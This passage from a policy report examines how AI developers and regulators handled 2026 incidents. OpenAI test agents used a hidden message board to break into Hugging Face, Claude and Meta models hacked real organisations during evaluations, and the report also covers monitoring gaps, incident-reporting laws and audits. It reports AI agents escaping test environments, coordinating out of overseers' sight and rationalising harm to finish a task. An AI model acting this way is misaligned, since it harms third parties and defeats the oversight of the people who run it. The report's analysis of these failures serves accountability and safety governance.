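OpenAI also took a week to recognise its own part in the intrusion. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a possible victim. Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, and on July 20 the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. So OpenAI's controls did expose the agents, but only after the main attack was over and Hugging Face had reported it to the police.

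Afterwards OpenAI began to rewrite its emergency procedures. Under the new protocol, a warning's severity will determine when staff must escalate it and which teams must respond. The protocol will specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once, and it wants tests to stop automatically if the people on call do not answer. These changes address the failures of June and July more directly than a new board structure would. But the changes still depend on staff classifying strange new behaviour as severe, which they failed to do in June.

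### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at its offices and took no payment. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

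The agreed terms of the investigation left out most of what matters for governance. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excludes the first warnings in May and the alert on July 19. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who knew what and why the tests continued.

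OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they marked in the text. One marked cut concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

The volume of material was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. They had no access to the other model, which had driven most of the attack.

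METR has said that a thorough investigation would require much more. According to The Decoder, this includes running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Most of this would help explain the models' behaviour, but to explain the company's decisions, investigators would also need internal messages, a record of who received each alert, and the minutes of any relevant board meeting.

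### The Safety and Security Committee's part

The SSC oversees model development as well as releases, so the warnings fell within its remit. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee would oversee the company's review. A month later, OpenAI wrote that the investigation and repairs had gone through its established safety governance. It described the committee's general role but no particular decision. The public still does not know:

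- whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May, June or early July
- whether it knew that some hacking tests ran without the usual monitoring
- whether it had any say in the restart on July 7
- what it has required of the company since

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain the committee's involvement and rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty. Directors may have breached that duty if they heard the warnings and put research speed first. If nobody told them, the failure lies first in how information reached them, and then possibly in their not having asked for it.

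The committee's power to halt a release was of little use, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that drove the attack. To prevent the intrusion, the committee would have had to set conditions for testing in advance or intervene after a warning. It had about six weeks to intervene between the first warning in late May and the models' escape, which came 11 days after the June alert. The models then needed only about three days to enter Hugging Face's systems. Part-time directors can hardly respond within three days, so they have to make sure beforehand that someone on duty can and will respond.

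### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 test runs from its own records on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete a simulated hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment.

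Published counts of Anthropic's incidents differ, for these reasons:

- **Three incidents** appeared in the first disclosure, on July 30. They affected three organisations.
- **Six test runs** made up those three incidents, because four runs attacked the same organisation.
- **Four incidents** has been the total since September 9, when Anthropic added one from January 2026 that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.
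- **A separate case** came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on August 4. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own testing, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic does not include this case in the four.

Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access, including a record of a break-in. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR's planned outside review of the incidents, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

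Anthropic's controls caught none of the four incidents at the time. In a letter, Representative Casar's office complained that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything either.

In the three lines model, the first line should have caught the mistake. Engineers at Anthropic or Irregular could have tested the connection before the exercise or watched the logs while it ran. A risk team should have noticed that the company usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had ended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

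In April the company began strengthening its defences across the whole organisation. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and withdrew more than 10% of them until staff had fixed them. But by its own account, the security work missed evaluations, especially outside firms' evaluations. An internal auditor could well have found that gap by comparing a list of everywhere the models ran with a list of what the company monitored.

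Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June. More monitoring will not prevent such errors unless somebody checks how staff handle the alerts.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, having learned more, it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test is sealed off, and to monitor it as it runs.

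There is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board's safety and risk committee knew of the problem before July 23. They could have asked earlier whether monitoring covered contractors, but few directors would think to ask that without help from an auditor or a risk officer.

### Meta's incident

On August 5 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, after a misconfiguration by Irregular again left internet access open. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular denied that the model had escaped from a sealed environment or done anything sophisticated.

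A letter released by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorises weaker safeguards during tests. Meta is responsible for that decision even if a contractor runs the test. It would have helped to have a rule that nobody may switch off a safeguard until an employee has confirmed that the model cannot reach the internet. Meta either had no such rule or did not apply it successfully.

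Meta and Anthropic differ greatly in who elects their directors, yet the same contractor's error affected both, and neither company noticed in time. How a company chooses its directors has little direct effect on whether an engineer checks a network connection. It could have more effect on how the company responds afterward, including how much it spends on searching for other cases and how openly it reports them.

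### Two ordinary security cases

Human intruders and dishonest employees also remain a threat, and Anthropic and OpenAI each had such a case in October 2026. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

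The staff who approve and monitor outside software failed to keep Cathedral out. The barrier between business systems and model weights seems to have held, and it matters more for public safety. As with Irregular, the weak point was a supplier. The board's safety and risk committee could reasonably ask for a list of every supplier whose failure would let an intruder or a model through.

On October 9 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the insider-threat programme that OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 was the control meant to catch this. The arrest is some evidence that detection worked, but the programme deserves credit only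 if it led to the discovery.

### Ratings of safety frameworks and company practice

Ratings, unlike incidents, compare companies on the same questions. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

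The gap between typical and best practice was largest for risk governance, a category that includes board oversight, audit, decision-making and transparency. The median score was 20%, while a company that combined its peers' best practices would have reached 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

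Low governance scores are harder to excuse than low scores for analysing risk. Researchers are still working out how to estimate the danger from a new model, but other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could appoint both without any scientific advance.

The study measures written commitments, so a company with excellent auditors would score zero if its framework did not mention them. A company could equally score well for commitments it does not keep. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models used internally, yet its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

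The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers conduct as well as frameworks. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, were in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. The panel gave these grades before the incidents of 2026.

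### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that the 16 signatory companies were keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

The 16 companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

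A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. The weights may still have been protected. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, but a developer can say how many people have access to its weights, or whether an outside firm has tested its defences, without giving a thief much help. Most companies published so little that outsiders cannot tell whether they kept the promise.

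The Hugging Face incident suggests that keeping the 2023 commitment might not have been enough. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products, and has since tightened control over access to model weights. Because the commitment held each company only to its own existing practice, OpenAI could have kept it and still had defences that its own models could get through.

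### Do special structures lead to better conduct?

Companies with special structures tend to score well. Anthropic came first in the framework study, OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, and the two had the best grades in the AI Safety Index. If structure were unrelated to those grades, the two would still have a one-in-ten chance of taking the top two places among the five large American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The grades are therefore weak evidence that structure matters, even before considering other explanations.

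The link arises partly because one of the index's indicators is a company's structure and mandate. A trust or a controlling nonprofit can therefore raise the grade directly, whether or not it changes any decision.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. People who worry about AI risk are more likely to put a trust or a nonprofit in charge of their company. They are also more likely to hire safety researchers and publish detailed frameworks, and they might have done so in an ordinary corporation. Google DeepMind is a rough comparison, because its founders sought an independent legal structure and Google refused. DeepMind came just behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the index and well ahead of Meta and xAI. The result is consistent with the concerns of founders and staff explaining much of the difference in grades. But DeepMind is only one company, and Google's wealth and long experience of security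 could also explain its grade.

Ratings based on published documents also favour companies that present themselves as careful, because these companies have more reason to publish.

The incidents suggest a less flattering comparison. The most serious known case happened at OpenAI, whose nonprofit has stronger formal powers over safety than the outside body at any other developer, and Anthropic has disclosed four more incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own test records. A company that never searches will have none to disclose, so ranking companies by disclosed incidents would unfairly penalize those that search most thoroughly.

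Comparing a company with its own past would avoid some of these problems, since many of the same people remain in charge. OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, and Anthropic's trust gained its majority in April 2026. But over the same period competition grew and models became much better at hacking, so a change in conduct could easily have another cause.

Records of individual decisions would be more informative. If directors with no stake in the profits delayed a model that executives wanted to release, and gave a safety reason, that would be direct evidence that a structure had affected a decision. The SSC's two formal requests for delay are the closest known examples, but their details are still not public.

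## What the law requires of AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can rewrite their safety frameworks when they choose, and OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders investigated the Hugging Face incident. Laws in the European Union and three American states limit this freedom. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.

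### Who must do what

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

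The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers similar dangers and also the manipulation of large populations. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The table combines the code with the penalties in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The state columns are based on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

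| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for new models; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework | Full text to the EU's AI Office | Published, reviewed yearly | As in California | As in California |
| At release | Report to the AI Office | Public report summarising risk assessments | As in California | As in California |
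| Internal use of models | Only if the risk is acceptable | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | As in California | As in California |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | External evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual independent audit |
| Whistleblowers | Separate EU directive | Protected | No provision | Protected |
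| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. By contrast, a fine of 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, which is more than the $300 million delay in the earlier example. A fine at the same rate on Anthropic in 2027 could be about $1 billion or more, since its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was roughly $33 billion.

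### The European Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models, document safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Code sets out how to do this. The European Commission says that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but that companies may choose another. For companies that sign the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it, and must take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

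TechInformed reported that more than 25 firms had signed the Code, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic has also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta rejected all of it as too restrictive. Meta still has the same duties under the Act but must find another way to show that it meets them.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to the following process:

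1. It writes a framework with measurable levels of risk and explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.
2. It tests the model and allows a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than an earlier safe one, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
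3. It continues to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.
4. By the time of release, it gives the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision and explains what would make the justification fail. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test.
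5. It updates the report after serious incidents or important changes, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

Of these rules, the third step comes closest to a duty to halt. Unlike the corresponding rule in OpenAI's compliance framework, it covers continued development. However, the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires it to explain that decision to a regulator, who may disagree.

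The Code is also much more specific about theft than the state laws, which only require a company to describe how it secures unreleased weights and then to follow that description. Signatories must encrypt the weights, keep a register of every device that stores them, check at least every six months who and what can reach them, and run background checks on people who might get access. The definition of an insider threat includes senior managers and AI models, so signatories must also guard against a model that tries to copy its own weights. A company may depart from a listed measure if it achieves the same goal another way.

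### Which incidents a company must report

The state laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four groups:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

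So if a foreign spy copied the weights of a company's best model, none of the three laws would clearly require the company to report the theft until somebody was hurt. That is a serious gap in rules meant to deal with stolen models, because a government that learned of the theft early might be able to limit the damage.

The Hugging Face incident also fits the definitions poorly. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board, so a regulator might argue that the agents deceived their developer. OpenAI could dispute both that this was deception and that it increased catastrophic risk.

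The European Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches expressly include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have had until about July 25 to report it, five days after recognising that its own models were involved. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

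All these deadlines start only once the company knows enough about what happened, so a short deadline helps only if the company's own monitoring works. For Anthropic's January 2026 incident, even a 72-hour deadline would not have started until August.

### Making a company's framework enforceable

Legislators have mostly built on AI companies' existing governance, mainly by turning a company's own safety framework into a legal duty. The California legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, weight security, outside testing and internal governance.

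Suppose a developer's framework promises that two outside firms will test every new model for hacking ability. If the developer releases a model that only one firm has tested, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A rival whose framework promises no outside tests can release an untested model without breaking this rule, because the law sets no minimum number of tests.

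The developer could also change its promise, and would have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. It could apparently remove the second test, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Critics could at least compare the new public document with the old one.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements extends beyond the framework to anything a developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that puts its strongest promises in a separate voluntary policy, as OpenAI does with its promise to halt development, could still face a penalty for misleading the public about them.

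Two features of New York's RAISE Act could make its rules stricter over time. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make regulations, including further reporting requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The final version brought the law closer to California's but kept some marked differences.

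### Required roles and audits

The European Code also describes the people a developer needs. A company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if it has:

- a board committee or other independent body that oversees how the company manages systemic risk
- executives in research or product development who are responsible for the risks their work creates
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors those risks and does not run research or product development
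- a head of internal audit or similar person who tells the board whether the system is adequate, with an internal audit team or its equivalent

The Code's arrangement is the three lines model with a board committee above it. OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's safety and risk committee are obvious candidates for the board committee role. Internal audit would be a bigger change for the many developers that have made no written commitment to it. But the Code lets companies adapt the arrangement to their own structure and lists internal auditors only "if available", so a signatory without them is not automatically in breach.

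Signatories must also ensure that everyone with these responsibilities has enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI names the SSC as its oversight body, the AI Office could ask who works for the committee. Campaigners have not been able to find this out from public documents.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require it to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking.

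The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and describes any material departures. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given real power to the senior staff responsible for them. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

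An audit of this kind would catch a company that broke its own monitoring rules but might miss one whose rules were too weak, because the auditor mainly compares conduct with the framework. When assessing internal controls, the auditor has some room to criticise a weak rule, but a lenient auditor could ignore it.

The law does not define a financial interest. Clearly, a developer can pay its auditor, and an auditor that owned shares in the developer would be disqualified. It is less clear whether an auditor could have a joint business group with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The definition will matter a lot because the developer chooses its own auditor.

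New York's legislators considered similar rules, but the final RAISE Act leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also sets lower fines than the original proposal.

### Protection for staff who report

California and Illinois protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI law. It also may not use a contract to prevent the report. The danger need not involve anything illegal, which addresses one of the main complaints in the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff.

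Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and their responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it.

Such a channel might have helped with the first warning at OpenAI in May 2026. By law, a report made through it would have had to reach the directors, though perhaps not until after the July break-in. The rule also helps only if an employee recognises that a danger is catastrophic, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not.

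The protection depends on whom the employee tells. Both laws cover reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Illinois law also covers reports to the state's emergency management agency. Neither law lists journalists or outside evaluators. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them over what they told evaluators. If so, these provisions might not have protected them. As more evaluators work inside companies, legislators could usefully extend the protection to reports made to them, at least where the evaluator has agreed to keep secrets.

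California's remedies for retaliation are considerably stronger than Illinois's. Once an employee in California shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also order temporary relief and award legal fees. Illinois's AI law has no such rules, creates no right to sue, and does not list retaliation among the violations subject to its civil penalties. Employees there would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. The EU applies a general whistleblower directive rather than special rules for AI.

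### No approval before release

None of these laws requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a model. New York and Illinois come closest in form, because they bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers details such as the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, and the state cannot refuse it because a model is dangerous. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Altman suggested this kind of registration to the Senate in 2023 as an alternative to licensing.

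The state agencies receive reports on models but have no power under these laws to stop a release. After a release, the European Commission may request under Article 93 that a company add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it, and a company that fails to comply risks a fine. The AI Office may not receive the full Model Report until the release, or sometimes up to 15 business days later if the company has supplied an interim report, so a decision about whether to request a withdrawal would often concern a model that people were already using.

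The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model for its own tests, and it can fine a company that supplies misleading information. Unlike the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, it does not need an invitation. The American laws give state agencies no comparable power to test models, though an attorney general may be able to subpoena documents, as California's did in the Hugging Face case.

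All four laws leave the choice of directors to the companies, so a developer can comply whether a nonprofit, a trust or a single founder controls its board. The state laws do not let members of the public sue for violations, and only the attorney general can seek the main penalties.

### The first investigations

Regulators have opened several inquiries, but none has yet led to a known fine under these laws. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. In October, on the advice of a scientific panel that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It sent each company two requests in all and had received their replies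 by November 24, KultureGeek reported. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

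The companies may have a good defence because the models were being tested. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models on the market and exempts earlier research. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would take effect if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

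The official's position is hard to apply because a developer can prevent an escape only while the model is in its test environment, when by this account the rules do not yet apply. The Commission has a better argument in the Code, whose signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognised that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law beyond what the Act covers. A company would also find it harder to claim the exemption when retesting a model already on sale.

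The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether the exemption covers escapes from tests, since it can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. If it does, the most serious known incidents at frontier developers will fall outside the EU's main AI law. The American state laws are clearer on this point. They define catastrophic risk to include risks from developing and storing a model, and they require assessments of internal use.

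California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident relies on older laws, which let the attorney general seek court-ordered changes to the company's conduct. SB 53 lets him seek only civil penalties for breaches of its rules on frameworks, reports and statements.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also using powers that predate AI. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the agency had demanded information from both companies about possible violations, reportedly including documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices,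 so if a developer tells customers that it follows certain safeguards and does not, the agency may be able to treat the claim as deceptive even if no AI law required the safeguards.

### Federal law after the November 2026 elections

The state laws have no federal equivalent. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The governors of Illinois, California and New York were in effect building a national standard state by state, since a developer that operates in all three has to meet the strictest rule on each subject.

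President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted in January 2026 that he had recently issued an executive order aimed at state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The new majority will also be able to block a bill that removes state rules without replacing them with adequate federal ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to press Congress for different terms, because they disagree about when federal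 law should override state law.

The states have allowed for a federal system. California and New York may accept a report under equivalent federal rules in place of their own incident reports. Illinois would let a developer satisfy the state's entire act by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules required independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House Accord would not currently qualify because it sets no binding requirements.

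## Internal governance and external regulation compared

A company's board can halt a model on suspicion alone, but it cannot make a rival do the same. Regulators can impose rules on all developers, though they usually learn of a danger later than the developers do. The table compares internal governance and external regulation on six tasks.

| Job | Stronger instrument at present | What could change this |
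|---|---|---|
| Seeing a risk early | Internal governance | Government testers with access to models in development |
| Acting fast | Internal governance | A regulator with standing power to stop a test or a release |
| Resisting commercial pressure | Regulation, if penalties are large | Directors whom staff and funders would support against management |
| Binding rivals alike | Regulation | Nothing that one company can do alone |
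| Being checked by outsiders | Regulation on paper; invited evaluators in published results | Court orders that make companies hand over records |
| Surviving a change of owners or leaders | Regulation by statute | Company rules that a public official can enforce |

### Seeing a risk early and acting fast

Developers see most dangers first because they hold the models, the test results and the logs. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about eight weeks before the public heard of the Hugging Face incident. They misjudged those signs, but no regulator had the chance to assess them.

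Companies can also act on concerns they cannot yet prove. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour that no published threshold covered. An agency would have needed legal grounds to make the same decision, and might have had to defend it in court.

Anthropic's latest delay is another example. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. It is also trying out a rule that bars anyone from using a new frontier model for research on making its successors more capable for 14 days after training.

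Legislatures act far more slowly than companies. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal in April 2021 to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that policymakers' early actions were at least a year out of step with AI's progress.

Passing a law is slow, but a regulator can act much faster under one that already exists. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) mentions that Italy's data protection authority initially banned ChatGPT. The authority acted in March 2023, less than two weeks after a leak of users' data, under a privacy law that was already in force. That legislation is slow is therefore a reason to give a regulator emergency powers in advance.

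### Resisting commercial pressure

*AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024) is the best-known case against relying on company governance. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure could be a model for others. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI had a charitable mission, a nonprofit in charge and investors without votes, which made it a favourable case for self-governance and its experience stronger evidence than a single company's would normally be. If self-governance failed there, it would probably do worse at an ordinary company.

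Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that Toner also said in a podcast interview that the chief executive is a board's main source of information about the company, so directors who cannot trust his word cannot oversee him. This problem remains no matter who appoints the directors, so a trust or nonprofit structure does not solve it.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied within days. They cited WilmerHale's review, which had rejected the idea that a safety concern required replacing Altman. If they were right, the crisis was a poor test of what happens when directors try to stop a dangerous model. The Safety and Security Committee later asked for two delays and reportedly met no resistance. The word "reliably" in Toner and McCauley's claim therefore matters. Company structures seem able to withstand moderate pressure, but there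 is no public example of one withstanding the kind of pressure OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

Roberto Tallarita, who applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI, reached a similar view. Board Agenda reported in December 2023 that he knew of no corporate design that had solved the problem. He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, and that good governance could help during a transition. He argued that only governments could manage catastrophic risks in the long term.

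Amodei now largely agrees. He wrote in an essay of November 30, 2026 that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Adding a fine to the release decision

In the earlier example, several more weeks of testing would cost a developer $300 million (D) and save its shareholders an expected $50 million (p × s × H). A director who counts only shareholders' money therefore releases the model early. Now suppose that the early release breaks the law. Let F be the fine and q the chance that the company has to pay it. Delay pays when:

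p × s × H + q × F > D

With these numbers, the expected fine, q × F, must exceed $250 million.

| Penalty | Size of the fine (F) | Chance of a fine needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Even a certain fine is far too small |
| EU, 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | $390 million | Above 64% |
| EU, 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 ($33.24 billion) | About $1 billion | Above about 25% |

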